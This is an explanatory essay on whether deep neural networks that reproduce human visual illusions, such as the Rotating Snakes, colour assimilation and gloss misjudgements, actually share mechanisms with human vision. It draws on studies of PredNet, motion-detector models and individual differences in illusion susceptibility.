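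This is a much better explanation than the matches alone provide, because it connects a property of natural images to a filter and the filter to an illusion. It also explains a failure. A filter that blurs colour mixes the surrounding colour into the target, so the target should shift towards its surroundings. In a classic colour-matching experiment, people adjust a patch on a neutral background until it looks like a test patch on a coloured one, and their matches shift away from the background colour. Gomez-Villa and colleagues ran the same test on their networks by searching for the patch that produced an equal response. All six networks shifted towards the background colour, and in those with four hidden layers the shift was about as large as the human shift in the opposite direction.

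A 17-layer network from another research group raises a bigger problem. It removed noise far better than the small networks, leaving 2 per cent of the clean image unrecovered compared with their 10 or 11 per cent, yet it showed almost no illusions. If illusions came simply from restoring images well, the best restorer should have shown them too. Gomez-Villa and colleagues reply that the network is highly specialised and had nothing to remove from figures that contain no noise. They add that 17 layers may be too many for a model of early vision.

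The first paper gives a more promising reply, which is that illusions are a side effect of using limited resources well. On this view, a system with few filters has to settle for a rough rule that works on most images. This changes the argument by making limited capacity part of the cause. The explanation is plausible for a retina, but the results only partly support it. In the colour test, networks with four hidden layers showed stronger illusions than those with two, despite having more capacity, so the effect does not simply shrink as networks grow.

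The diffusion models that show human-like shifts in brightness are much larger than the 17-layer network. *The Art of Deception* (2024) reports these shifts, and similar ones in colour, in the models' latent space, the compressed code in which many of them work. According to *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, the shifts appear when a model runs in reverse, from a finished picture back towards noise. A large network trained to remove noise can therefore show an illusion in its internal code, and the 17-layer network might have given a different result if someone had examined its inner layers instead of its output. *The Art of Deception* also used text-to-image models to generate new illusions in realistic pictures, and these fooled people. That is better evidence than another match on a textbook figure, because the models' errors predicted human errors that nobody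 had yet recorded.

Sometimes the illusion is so close to the task that the task almost explains it. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* cites an example from Saha and colleagues (2026), who used edge-based networks. A network can't rebuild a surface from its edges without filling it in. The assumption that human vision faces the same task still needs defending, and it would hold if later stages of the brain received mainly information about edges.

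### The missing comparison

The premise researchers most often leave untested is that other networks lack the illusion. Neither restoration paper describes an untrained network or one trained on images with unnatural statistics. The comparison with conventional filters is useful, but it does not show what the training contributed.

A simple filter can produce an illusion in either direction, depending on its weights. If a grey target has a value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a filter that adds 0.8 times the target to 0.2 times its surroundings gives 0.4 on a black background and 0.6 on a white one, which is assimilation. A filter that subtracts 0.2 times the surroundings from 1.2 times the target gives 0.6 on black and 0.4 on white, which is simultaneous contrast. A network with random weights contains filters of both kinds, so it may well show an illusion whose direction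 depends on chance, as Ranka and Chopra's untrained denoisers did. One trained network that errs in the human direction is therefore weak evidence that training produced the error. A fair test would be to train many networks from different random starting points and check whether they agree with people more consistently than they did before training.

Even if untrained networks did consistently share the human direction, a defender of the argument could still look for the illusion's purpose in the networks' design. Engineers adopted local filters because they work well on photographs, and evolution may have built something similar into the eye for the same reason. This is a fair reply, but the defender would be giving up the original claim, since the explanation would now rest on the architecture. The next step would be to compare architectures instead of training sets.

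The same gap appears in research on faces. In the Thatcher illusion, flipped eyes and mouth look grotesque in an upright face but are hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* tested 25 image and video generators on 140 faces by measuring how much the alteration increased each model's prediction error. The increase was far larger for upright faces. Human ratings show the same pattern, and in the best case they correlated with the increase at 0.84 across individual pairs of pictures. The models probably show the effect because their training photographs mostly contain upright faces. But showing this would require training a generator mainly on upside-down faces and finding that the effect reverses.

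### Changing the images

Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, ran an experiment of this sort on the illusion that faint stripes move more slowly than bold ones. They slid small patches from 200 photographs in eight directions at eight speeds, all equally common, and trained a network to identify the direction and speed from six frames. It got about 80 per cent of new clips right, compared with 1.6 per cent by chance. The network estimated lower speeds for faint stripes than for bold ones, and a diagonal direction for a thin, faint rhombus. This counts against the explanation that the illusion reflects experience of a mostly slow world, since the network had no such experience.

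The researchers traced the bias to another regularity in their clips, where contrast, measured over both space and time, tends to rise with speed. This happens because neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a slowly moving image changes less from one frame to the next than a fast one. The correlation was only 0.19, but it was enough for the network to learn that low contrast suggests slow movement.

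They then retrained the network on clips with the relationship reversed, so that slow clips had higher contrast and fast ones had lower contrast. The illusion also reversed, and the network now estimated higher speeds for faint stripes. They also tested the property that Weiss and colleagues had proposed, by making slow clips twice as common as fast ones, or the other way round. Both versions still estimated lower speeds for faint stripes. They trained ten networks for each of these conditions, so the results are unlikely to be due to a lucky starting point. These results are much stronger evidence than the absence of an illusion in an untrained network, because they link the illusion's direction to a specific property of the images.

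The researchers also tested the explanation on eight people. If the slow-world account is right, anything that makes speed harder to judge should make movement look slower. Lowering the contrast did so. Making the stripes speed up and slow down at random did not produce a significant bias, even though it made people's judgements less certain than low contrast did. With eight people, a modest bias could have gone unnoticed, but the direct comparison between the two conditions was also evidence for contrast as the cause (p = 0.008). Rideaux and Welchman argue that earlier Bayesian models identified the wrong piece of prior knowledge, not that the Bayesian approach itself is wrong.

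Benham's top offers a similar test with colour. The top is a disc with a black-and-white pattern of arcs, and people see faint colours when it spins. In *Predictive Networks Generate Motion-Induced Color Illusions*, Ueda, Sinapayen and Watanabe (2026) trained networks to predict the next frame of natural videos and then showed them the spinning top. The predicted frames also contained faint colours. To find the source of these colours, the researchers used simpler training material, first 3D computer graphics and then flat animations of moving red, green and blue squares. The colours of the moving objects in training largely determined the colours the networks gave the top. The researchers propose that a predictive network learns to associate patterns of motion with colours and then treats the arcs as moving objects.

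The National Institute for Basic Biology's press release, *Why Do We See Colors in a Black-and-White Top?* (2026), concludes only that the colours may not arise entirely in the retina and may partly reflect the brain's predictions. Nautilus' *AI Can See Optical Illusions* (2026) goes further. It reports that the network's colours changed as they do for people when the researchers moved the arcs or reversed the spin, and that the network had learned to work in the same way as biological ones. The training experiments don't support the claim about biological networks, because they concern what the network's illusion depends on, not how a brain produces its own. To explain why people see the colours, somebody would also have to measure which colours go with which movements in everyday scenes and show that these pairings predict the colours people see on particular arcs.

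### Changing the task

The other way to test the premise is to keep the images and change what the network learns from them. *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss* (Storrs, Anderson and Fleming, 2021) does this for gloss, which people often misjudge because a surface's shape and lighting also affect its highlights. The researchers trained some networks only to model computer-generated pictures of surfaces, without telling them which surfaces were glossy. They trained others to report gloss directly, using the correct answers.

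The networks trained without correct answers predicted human judgements of gloss better than the networks trained with them, including the errors people made on individual pictures. They also predicted those judgements better than the true physical gloss did. This fits the view that people, who rarely get a correct measurement of gloss to learn from, learn regularities in what they see and make errors where those regularities are ambiguous. The result also shows that a network can learn to judge gloss from suitable images and still make different errors from people, depending on its training objective. Describing the task as "seeing gloss" is therefore too vague to explain the illusion.

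Other illusions have the opposite problem, because several tasks produce the same one. Removing noise, removing blur and correcting for lighting all produced the Hong-Shevell, White and gradient illusions in greyscale. The first restoration paper suggested that researchers might sort illusions by the task that causes them, but its own results show few differences between tasks. Only the network that removed blur showed the greyscale Chevreul illusion, and the one that removed noise showed the colour version slightly. We can't tell from a match on the White illusion, for example, which of these tasks, if any, causes it in people.

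Defenders can answer that all the tasks require a system to separate what is typical of natural scenes from what is not. Gomez-Villa and colleagues conclude that simple illusions of brightness and colour appear in any system that performs basic visual tasks in natural environments. This answer is reasonable, but the broader claim is more open to exceptions, and their own 17-layer network looks like one. A safer claim is that natural images make certain illusions likely in small networks of a certain design.

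The last step of the argument is an inference from networks to people. A network that acquires an illusion from natural images shows one way to acquire it, but people may acquire it differently. The best support for this step comes from predictions about people that nobody would have made without the explanation. In *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, Sinapayen and Watanabe (2021) used video prediction networks to generate new still images that appear to move, and people saw the movement too. This shows that the match between the networks' errors and human vision extends beyond the known illusions, but not that prediction causes the errors.

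Weiss and colleagues predict that, if a single value of k governs all of a person's motion illusions, people who greatly underestimate the speed of faint stripes will also make larger errors about the direction of certain overlapping patterns. If the two errors were clearly uncorrelated, that would count against the explanation, even though k does not describe any particular circuit.

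## Whether a match shows a shared mechanism

Some researchers take a match as evidence of a shared process. Sinapayen and Watanabe argue that two systems that make the same errors may work in the same way. They propose a four-step test: document a human error, reproduce it in a network, find new errors in the network, and check whether people make those errors too. They argue that a network that passes is more likely to share basic functions with human vision, and not just resemble it superficially. They consider a video prediction network to have passed this test with illusions of movement in still pictures.

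A shared illusion can look like good evidence of a shared mechanism because errors seem more revealing than correct answers. If two students give the same right answer in an exam, the teacher learns little about whether they worked together, but if they give the same strange wrong answer, the teacher suspects that they did. This suspicion is reasonable only if there are few ways to arrive at that answer. If the question contains a trap that catches half the class, the shared error is weak evidence that the two worked together.

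### One output, several processes

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, opened the 2023 exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. It makes the general case against inferring a shared mechanism from a match, using an example from Guest and Martin (2021). A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the digital clock counts the vibrations of a crystal and the mechanical clock runs on a spring and gears. Comparing the two at more times of day would never reveal this difference, but taking out the digital clock's battery would.

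Networks and people can also agree because of a *confound*, an image feature that happens to vary along with the one people use. Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added a small patch of pixels to photographs, positioned according to the object's category. A network trained on these photographs learned to classify them by the patch. The researchers then compared the network with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, using a common method that measures whether two systems represent the same pairs of images as similar. For some patch positions, this network matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

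Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, asked people and a 50-layer network to tell whether a drawing contained a closed outline, a task that seems to require a view of the whole figure. People were right 88 per cent of the time and the network 99.95 per cent. But when the researchers changed the width or colour of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while people did just as well with white lines as with black ones. High accuracy on the original drawings therefore doesn't show that people and the network both follow the line round to see whether it closes.

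The researchers also trained a network that could use only small patches of the drawing, 33 pixels across. It could not follow an outline all the way round, yet it was right almost 90 per cent of the time. It often relied on a loose end next to a short edge, which occurred only in drawings without a closed outline. The 50-layer network apparently used yet another method, because it correctly classified some drawings that the patch-based network got wrong.

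Funke and colleagues call a mechanism sufficient for a result if a system that has it can produce the result, and necessary if no system can produce the result without it. Earlier researchers had found that small networks struggled to learn to judge whether two shapes in a picture were the same, but a version with an attention mechanism succeeded. They concluded that feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones, was probably important for such judgements. Funke and colleagues then trained a larger network without feedback, and it learned the task well from 28,000 pictures, compared with the million used in the earlier work. This showed that feedback was not necessary for the task, although it had helped in one design.

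If a network shows an illusion, that is at best evidence that something in the network is sufficient to produce it. The match doesn't establish whether the brain uses the same mechanism.

### What makes a test severe

Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test claims of similarity severely, an idea they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. She states its minimum requirement, called weak severity, in Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*. Under this requirement, data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of exposing the claim's flaws. A severe test must also be one that the claim would probably fail if it were false.

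A test of direction on a single figure is not severe, since an arbitrary bias would pass it about half the time. Five independent figures would reduce that chance to 1 in 32. But five variants of the same figure are hardly independent, because a confound that produces the match on one will probably produce it on all five. Adding figures therefore makes a test more severe only if the rival explanations predict different results for them.

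Before testing whether a network and people share the process behind an illusion, a researcher should be able to name results that would count against the claim. For example, the network might show the same effect on a control figure that gives people no illusion. It might fail on a variant that works well for people, or respond to the figure's parts differently than people do. Copies of the network with different random starting weights might disagree. To look for such results, the researcher needs to know how human perception changes when the figure changes, but not the mechanism behind it.

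### Rotating Snakes

The Rotating Snakes illusion, designed by the psychologist Akiyoshi Kitaoka, is a good test case because researchers have carried out several of these checks on it. Its rings are made of small elements that repeat in the order black, blue, white, yellow. The rings appear to turn in the direction of that sequence, although nothing in the picture moves. The illusion also works in shades of grey. The rotation disappears if the pattern's symmetry is changed so that the sequence no longer has a direction.

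Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, tested PredNet, a four-layer video prediction network based on predictive coding. They trained it on about 530,000 frames of video from cameras on the caps of visitors to Disney World. They then gave it 20 frames of a new scene and had it predict the next three. They measured movement with optical flow analysis, which estimates how far points in a picture shift from one frame to the next.

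The researchers first checked that the network could predict real rotation. They tested it on a video of a propeller that was not in its training data, and the predicted propeller turned in the correct direction. They then gave it 20 identical frames of the Rotating Snakes. The correct prediction was another identical frame, but after training on about 400,000 or more frames, the network predicted a slight rotation in the direction that people see. With four rings in one picture, it predicted clockwise and anticlockwise rotation in the right places. The average shift was 0.081 pixels, compared with 0.013 in a control with the same shapes and colours but no illusion.

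This was a better test than a single match. A network that predicted rotation for any colourful ring would have failed on the control, and one with a general clockwise bias would have failed on the four rings. The researchers concluded that the results support predictive coding as one basis of illusory motion. They also acknowledged differences from human vision, such as that people do not see a ring turn while they attend directly to it, so they would be unlikely to see all four turn at once.

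Funke and colleagues argue that the mechanisms must be different, because people need small eye movements or blinks to see the illusion and PredNet has neither. This is a serious objection, but it doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. People also see the rotation when the picture flashes up briefly, so the trigger may be a sudden change in the image on the eye. PredNet starts each sequence with its internal activity at zero, so the first frame is arguably a sudden change as well. The triggers could also differ while some of the later processing is the same, but the 2018 experiment did not test this.

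### A simpler process with the same result

A much simpler system also produces the illusion. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, modelled it with an array of motion detectors of a kind that vision scientists have used since the 1950s. Each detector compares two neighbouring points at two moments. The model is not trained and does not predict future frames.

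Suppose the greyscale pattern suddenly appears on a uniform grey background, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. The elements are black (0), dark grey (0.05), white (1) and light grey (0.5), and then black again. Each detector's signal is proportional to the step in brightness between two neighbours, so the four signals are in proportion to:

+0.05, +0.95, −0.5, −0.5

They add up to zero, because the sequence ends where it began, so there is no overall signal of motion. But nerve cells often saturate, which means that a doubling of the input less than doubles the output. Taking the square root of each step while keeping its sign is a simple way to imitate this:

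+0.22 + 0.97 − 0.71 − 0.71 ≈ −0.22

Saturation weakens the signal from the one large step more than the signals from the two medium steps, which leaves a net signal of motion in one direction. Because the same four elements repeat all the way round the ring, it appears to turn.

With greys of 0.25 and 0.75, the steps up and down are the same size, so they cancel even after saturation. With greys of 0.5 and 0.95, the signal reverses. In an earlier experiment, Bach and Atala-Gérard found that people see a reversed rotation for certain greys, and the model predicts it for roughly the same ones. However, the reversed rotation is as strong as the normal one in the model, whereas people see it only weakly.

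The researchers offered PredNet as the fifth model of the illusion. The other four were built to produce the illusion in the standard figure, and PredNet turned out to produce it too, so a match on that figure is not evidence for one model over another. The reversal for certain greys is much more useful, because some of the models do not predict it. Predictive coding and motion detectors are not mutually exclusive explanations, however. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, point out that a visual system might develop detectors with these properties because it needs to predict. That is a claim about why the mechanism exists, and it would still need evidence that prediction produces such detectors.

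### Closer tests of PredNet

Kirubeswaran and Storrs first repeated the original test with a trained PredNet that Watanabe's team had shared. The network passed again and also predicted the direction of motion people see in a coloured version of the Fraser-Wilcox illusion, a related figure with smooth gradients. They then trained ten more networks with the same design and on the same video, but with different random starting weights.

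| Test | People | Shared PredNet | Ten new copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured Rotating Snakes | rotation | same direction | 4 same direction, 1 opposite, 5 weak or no rotation |
| Symmetric control | no rotation | no rotation | no rotation |
| Greyscale Rotating Snakes | rotation | no rotation | no rotation |
| Coloured Fraser-Wilcox figure | clockwise | clockwise | 4 clockwise, 4 anticlockwise |
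| Bars with a brightness gradient | direction depends on brightness | direction depends on contrast with the background | mixed |

Five of the new copies predicted a clear rotation for the coloured snakes, and four of them matched the direction people see. If both directions were equally likely, at least four of five would match about 19 per cent of the time. The even split on the Fraser-Wilcox figure also suggests that the direction depends largely on the random starting weights. If so, the 2018 result describes one trained network, and another with the same design and training video may not reproduce it.

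The strongest evidence against a shared process is PredNet's failure on the greyscale figure. People see the illusion in grey, and the motion-detector model needs only differences in brightness. Kirubeswaran and Storrs considered whether grey pictures were too unfamiliar to networks trained on colour video, so they trained another ten copies on greyscale video. None of these predicted rotation either, bringing the number of failed networks to 21. As a result, the researchers could not check whether PredNet reproduces the reversal for certain greys.

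They also tested the pattern's parts by showing the networks pairs of neighbouring bars, such as black next to blue. Some simple theories hold that brighter or higher-contrast elements reach the brain sooner, and they predict that certain pairs should seem to move backwards. But in an earlier experiment, people saw motion in the same direction for all the pairs. The shared PredNet predicted motion in that direction for three of the four coloured pairs and two of the four grey ones, and never predicted the reverse. On its own, this result would have looked like good evidence of a similar process. For every pair, however, some of the ten new copies predicted motion in the human direction and others predicted the opposite. A copy's response to the pairs also had no clear relation to its response to the whole figure.

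Recordings from the shared network did not reveal a known biological mechanism either. In macaques, the delay before motion-sensitive cells respond depends on an element's contrast, and these delays predict the direction of the illusion. Kirubeswaran and Storrs recorded activity in PredNet's first layer as single bars appeared and found no such delays, although responses to different bars developed somewhat differently over time.

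They suggest that PredNet's rotation may have a more mundane cause. The network's predictions are imprecise, and low-contrast parts of a picture may fade sooner than high-contrast ones. Optical flow analysis could then mistake the uneven fading for movement. A symmetric control would not reveal this error, because fading in opposite directions would cancel out. The explanation fits the gradient bar results fairly well, but it doesn't obviously account for the failure on grey snakes, and nobody has confirmed it.

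Two findings favour PredNet. First, people also vary. In the original study of the Fraser-Wilcox illusion, 41 per cent of participants saw no motion, motion in the opposite direction to the majority, or alternating motion. Disagreement among copies of PredNet is therefore not decisive by itself, although people do not vary in this way over whether the Rotating Snakes work in grey. Second, PredNet's response is not limited to one picture. *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2022) reports that such networks, given 1,500 images including paintings, photographs and motion illusions, clearly separated a group of illusions from the other images.

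### New illusions, tested on people

The last step of Sinapayen and Watanabe's test may be the most severe, because it uses the network to predict human errors that nobody has recorded. They used an algorithm that generates pictures, keeps those in which PredNet predicts the most suitable motion, alters them slightly and repeats. In March 2025 they showed ten images to 293 people, who rated any movement from 0 to 5. The researchers divided each person's ratings by that person's highest, so the scores ran from 0 to 1.

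The Rotating Snakes had a median score of 1 and the classic Fraser-Wilcox figure 0.25. The black-and-white images designed to rotate scored between these. The new colour images had a median of 0, the same as a control image in which the network predicted no motion. However, about a third of participants saw some movement in the colour images. So the method produced new illusions, but they were much weaker than the best human design.

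PredNet's contribution is less clear. The researchers arranged every picture in concentric bands with alternating directions, much like the Rotating Snakes. Their scoring rule also favoured features common to known illusions, such as many motion signals that agree with their neighbours. Simpler scoring rules produced pictures in which PredNet predicted motion but people saw none. The success therefore depended partly on human knowledge of illusions. Running the same algorithm with Bach and Atala-Gérard's motion detectors in place of PredNet would be a useful comparison. If the resulting pictures produced equally strong illusions, the success would not favour predictive coding.

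PredNet did poorly on a more demanding test, predicting the type of movement. It predicted that four of the new images would appear to expand or shrink, but only one looked that way to most of the people who saw it move. For the other three, people mainly reported rotation.

### Ten motion models in 2026

Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, compared ten other networks and models that estimate motion. They showed them a still picture, simulated the picture suddenly appearing, and simulated eye movements by shifting the picture diagonally by 15 to 120 pixels in each direction. They scored each model's estimated motion from −1 (rotation opposite to what people see) to 1 (a perfect match).

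None of the ten models produced the smooth rotation that people report in the illusion. Nine of them detected real rotation, so a general inability to represent rotation does not explain most of the failures. Dual, a model that combines detectors for changes in brightness with a second pathway that learns more complex motion, came closest but fell far short. It did best when the picture shifted by about as much as it does on the eye during a microsaccade, a tiny involuntary eye movement.

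Dual passed some tests that PredNet failed. It responded to both the greyscale and the blue-yellow snakes, its scores on the matching controls were near zero, and mirror-image figures reversed its response. It also agreed best with Bach and Atala-Gérard's human data on different greys, although some of its scores there were negative. But for red-green snakes it often estimated rotation in the wrong direction, while most people see all three versions turn the same way. It also failed on related drift illusions. The evidence that Dual shares part of the human process is mixed, though better than the evidence for PredNet.

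Rosario and colleagues suggest that explanations based only on simple motion detectors may be incomplete, because the models in their comparison that relied on such detectors failed. That conclusion seems premature. In Bach and Atala-Gérard's model, the illusion depends on saturation before the detectors' signals are added together. A model with similar detectors but without that saturation would miss the illusion, and its failure would be little evidence against Bach and Atala-Gérard's model.

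### Prediction and explanation

Many of the replies to Bowers and colleagues defended networks as models of vision without defending the inference from a shared error to a shared process. In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) argue that a good model must both predict and explain, because an explanation that predicts nothing cannot be trusted and prediction alone does not help anyone understand vision. They also value models that take images as input, because experiments can refute the predictions of such models. They regard any difference between networks and people as one that may not hold for later networks. For instance, networks used to classify objects mainly by texture, but some newer ones rely on shape much as people do.

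The history of the Rotating Snakes partly supports them, since PredNet failed on the greyscale figure and Dual later had some success with it. But this reply changes the claim. Although it gives researchers a reason to keep building networks, it gives them no reason to believe that a network that matches people today works as human vision does. The requirement for an explanation also counts against inferring a shared mechanism from a match, since a match alone is a prediction without an explanation.

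In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues deny that they want to abandon networks, and they accept that controlled experiments also involve prediction. They care about whether a study changes something to test a hypothesis about how the model makes its predictions. In a later comment on Error Statistics, Bowers gives an example from outside vision. Centaur, a model of human behaviour, predicted the results of 159 out of 160 psychology experiments better than existing cognitive models did. When his team changed the materials in a memory test, Centaur could often recall 256 digits, while people recall about seven, so its predictions had not depended on a human-like memory.

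### Comparing models by likelihood

Love and Mok see little point in trying to falsify models that everyone already knows to be wrong and incomplete. According to Bowers and colleagues, they would instead use Bayesian methods to find which available model is most likely given the data. This is a sensible way to choose between imperfect models, and it avoids discarding a useful one because of a single failure.

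A Bayesian calculation does not make a weak match any stronger. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shared process is as likely as not before the test and would produce a match 90 per cent of the time. If an unrelated process would also produce a match 50 per cent of the time, a match raises the probability of a shared process to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or 64 per cent. If an unrelated process would produce one only 5 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 95 per cent. The Bayesian calculation and the severe test therefore both depend largely on how easily the match could have occurred without a shared process.

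The choice of data also affects which model looks best. On the coloured snakes alone, PredNet looks like a good model. Once the data include the greyscale version, the motion detectors do better, although they do not predict future frames. Bowers and colleagues argue more generally that a Bayesian comparison that included the main findings of psychology would often favour models that can't process photographs. Love and Mok's approach therefore also changes the claim, which becomes that the network is the best model we have for these data rather than that it works as people do.

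### Networks as a language for hypotheses

Golan and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, not a single hypothesis. On this view, PredNet's failure counts only against PredNet. This is right, and it is a good answer to anyone who would reject all networks because of a few failures. But a success likewise supports only the hypothesis that the particular network expresses, and someone has to specify that hypothesis.

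The hypothesis behind PredNet was supposed to be predictive coding. But ten copies with the same predictive design and training video gave conflicting results, so predictive coding alone cannot explain the original network's match. Rosario and colleagues came closer to using networks in the way Golan and colleagues recommend. They took a model that differs from Dual mainly in lacking its second pathway and retrained it on the data used to train Dual. It still matched people much less well than Dual did. This comparison tests a hypothesis about the second pathway, which a match by Dual alone would not have done.

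### Do harder tasks force systems to converge?

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins offer the one reply that could save the inference. They argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. Clocks can have very different mechanisms because almost any regular process can keep time, but seeing is far more demanding. If evolution and training have both found systems that see well, those systems probably share important features, at least at a fairly abstract level of description. If Cao and Yamins are right, a shared process is likely even before anyone tests an illusion, and a match is further evidence for it.

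The argument is somewhat persuasive, because there are probably fewer ways to recognize thousands of objects in any light and from any angle than there are to build a clock. But it is weaker when a network's task is narrower than the brain's, as it often is. Bowers and colleagues point out that evolution shaped human vision for many purposes, by modifying what was already there, while engineers usually train a network for one. They also note that networks with very different designs can predict brain responses about equally well. Either these networks work in similar ways despite their designs, as Cao and Yamins would expect, or the prediction scores are too coarse to detect the differences between them.

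Motion illusions offer a more direct test. According to Rosario and colleagues, current networks outperform people on many tests of motion estimation, which is a hard task. If only human-like solutions could succeed at it, most of these networks should show the Rotating Snakes illusion, but almost none do. One could reply that the purpose of human vision is not to estimate the movement of every pixel, or that the illusion depends on details that the task doesn't determine. Both replies are plausible, but anyone who accepts the second has no reason to expect two systems that succeed at the task to share those details.

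PredNet's ten copies did not converge, but they may not have predicted video well enough for the convergence argument to apply. Of the 11 networks that Kirubeswaran and Storrs evaluated, only eight predicted video better than a rule that repeats the previous frame. A defender of the argument can fairly say that a harder task, done well, would have left fewer solutions. But if PredNet predicts too poorly for the argument to apply, the argument doesn't support the original match either. The better predictors also tended slightly to show less illusory motion, the opposite of what one would expect if good prediction led to the illusion. A proper test would require training many networks that predict video well and differ in design, and first checking whether they all respond to the snakes in the same way, in colour and in grey.

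## Which illusions reveal a general process, and which may be peculiarities

The Rotating Snakes illusion could come from a quirk of human eyes and brains that other good visual systems lack. If so, even a future network that passed every test on it, in colour and in grey, and clearly shared the human process might matter little to a general theory of vision. Lonnqvist and colleagues call such illusions idiosyncratic, but the word can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is not necessarily evidence for another.

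### What "idiosyncratic" can mean

An illusion is *hardware-specific* if it depends on a physical feature of human eyes or brains that another capable visual system need not have. Filling-in at the blind spot is a clear example. Each eye has no light-sensitive cells where the optic nerve leaves it. People can still see an unbroken surface there because, as Bowers and colleagues describe, early visual cortex actively fills in the missing signals. A network that receives a complete photograph has no missing signals to fill in.

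The Müller-Lyer and Ponzo illusions are both *unexplained*, meaning that researchers have no accepted account of their cause. A common explanation of the Ponzo illusion is that the visual system corrects for distance, much as Gregory proposed for the Müller-Lyer lines. But *Influences of orientation on the Ponzo, contrast, and Craik-O’Brien-Cornsweet illusions* reports that the illusion also occurs when the figure gives no impression of a difference in distance, so this correction can't be the whole cause.

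An illusion is *isolated* if people who see it strongly are no more likely than anyone else to see other illusions strongly.

An illusion can be hardware-specific, unexplained or isolated without having the other two properties. Filling-in at the blind spot is hardware-specific, but its purpose is fairly clear. The Müller-Lyer illusion is unexplained, but it is probably not specific to human hardware, because other animals respond to it too. *Response to geometrical visual illusions in non-human animals*, which pools earlier studies, reports average effect sizes of 0.41 for the Müller-Lyer figure, 0.45 for the Ponzo figure and 0.48 for the Zöllner figure, in which short strokes make parallel lines look tilted. However, animal eyes and brains are related to ours, so a system with a different origin might still lack these illusions. An isolated illusion may come from a process that every good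 visual system needs, if that process produces only one illusion.

A general theory can clearly leave out only hardware-specific illusions. Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that illusions may be mere failures of the visual system, partly because most are unexplained and partly because there is evidence that they are isolated. Both are good reasons for uncertainty, but neither shows that an illusion is hardware-specific.

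### Do people who see one illusion strongly see others strongly?

Much of the evidence on isolation comes from Michael Herzog's laboratory at EPFL in Lausanne, which also produced the paper by Lonnqvist and colleagues. In *About individual differences in vision* (2017), Grzeczkowski, Clarke and colleagues tested 144 visitors, aged 6 to 81, at the opening of a convention centre. The visitors adjusted one target until it matched another, twice for each of six illusions: the Ebbinghaus, Müller-Lyer, White and tilt illusions, simultaneous contrast, and a version of the Ponzo illusion with discs in a photographed hallway. The researchers excluded 31 people with extreme settings and analysed the other 113.

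The measure of agreement was the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two measures have no linear relationship. People's two settings for the same illusion correlated at between 0.50 and 0.74, so the differences between people were fairly stable. Across illusions, only one of the 15 pairs, Ebbinghaus and Ponzo, correlated significantly. Its r was 0.23 (p = 0.01), so one illusion accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. With 15 pairs tested, even this correlation may be due to chance. The other 14 coefficients lay between −0.12 and 0.16.

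Noisy measurements can hide a real relationship. The correlation that researchers should expect to observe is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between them appears as only 0.3. Cretenoud, Karimpur and colleagues (2019) corrected for this and compared correlations between different illusions with those between variants of the same illusion in *Factors underlying visual illusions are illusion-specific but not feature-specific*. The table gives the share of coefficients above 0.3, with the corrected share in brackets.

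| Experiment | People analysed | Variants of the same illusion | Different illusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebbinghaus figure in 19 variants | 80 | 85% (96%) | not tested |
| Ten illusions in four brightness and colour conditions | 21 | 100% (100%) | 27% (55%) |
| Five illusions at four orientations | 20 | 97% (100%) | 16% (32%) |

A person who is strongly susceptible to one Ebbinghaus figure is usually susceptible to others, even if the discs become squares or tennis balls. Different illusions are clearly less closely related, but the corrected figure of 55 per cent is too high to dismiss. In simulations of the ten-illusion experiment, about 15 per cent of the correlations between completely unrelated illusions exceeded 0.3, and the share never reached the observed 27 per cent. The researchers accept that the true correlations in that experiment were probably not zero. In the five-illusion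 experiment, chance alone would have produced about 20 per cent, slightly more than they found.

Unstable measurements probably do not explain the weak correlations. Cretenoud, Grzeczkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Individual differences in the perception of visual illusions are stable*, found that the differences between people persisted over time and across two measurement methods.

The laboratory's newest study, *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?* (Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues, 2026), tested 30 people on 13 illusions. Most correlations between illusions were again weak, except those between variants of the same illusion and between two closely related illusions in which people fail to see small shapes away from the centre of a uniform pattern. The study also could not confirm earlier reports that illusions are weaker in people with a larger primary visual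 cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. But with only 30 people, a correlation below about 0.37 would not have been significant, so the study could easily have missed moderate links.

Other groups have found stronger relationships. *Perceptual similarity and the neural correlates of geometrical illusions* reports that the geometrical illusions it tested were all related to one another, but not to a contrast illusion. In *A novel visual illusion paradigm provides evidence for a general factor*, Makowski, Te and colleagues (2023) gave 250 people 1,340 trials each, covering ten illusions. Instead of matching targets by appearance, participants had to say quickly which of two was really longer or larger, for example, and the researchers measured how much a stronger inducer increased their errors. A single general factor explained 48 per cent of the variation in the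 data. It was strongly related to the vertical-horizontal illusion (0.83) and the Müller-Lyer illusion (0.76), but only weakly to the Delboeuf illusion (0.19), in which a ring changes the apparent size of a circle inside it.

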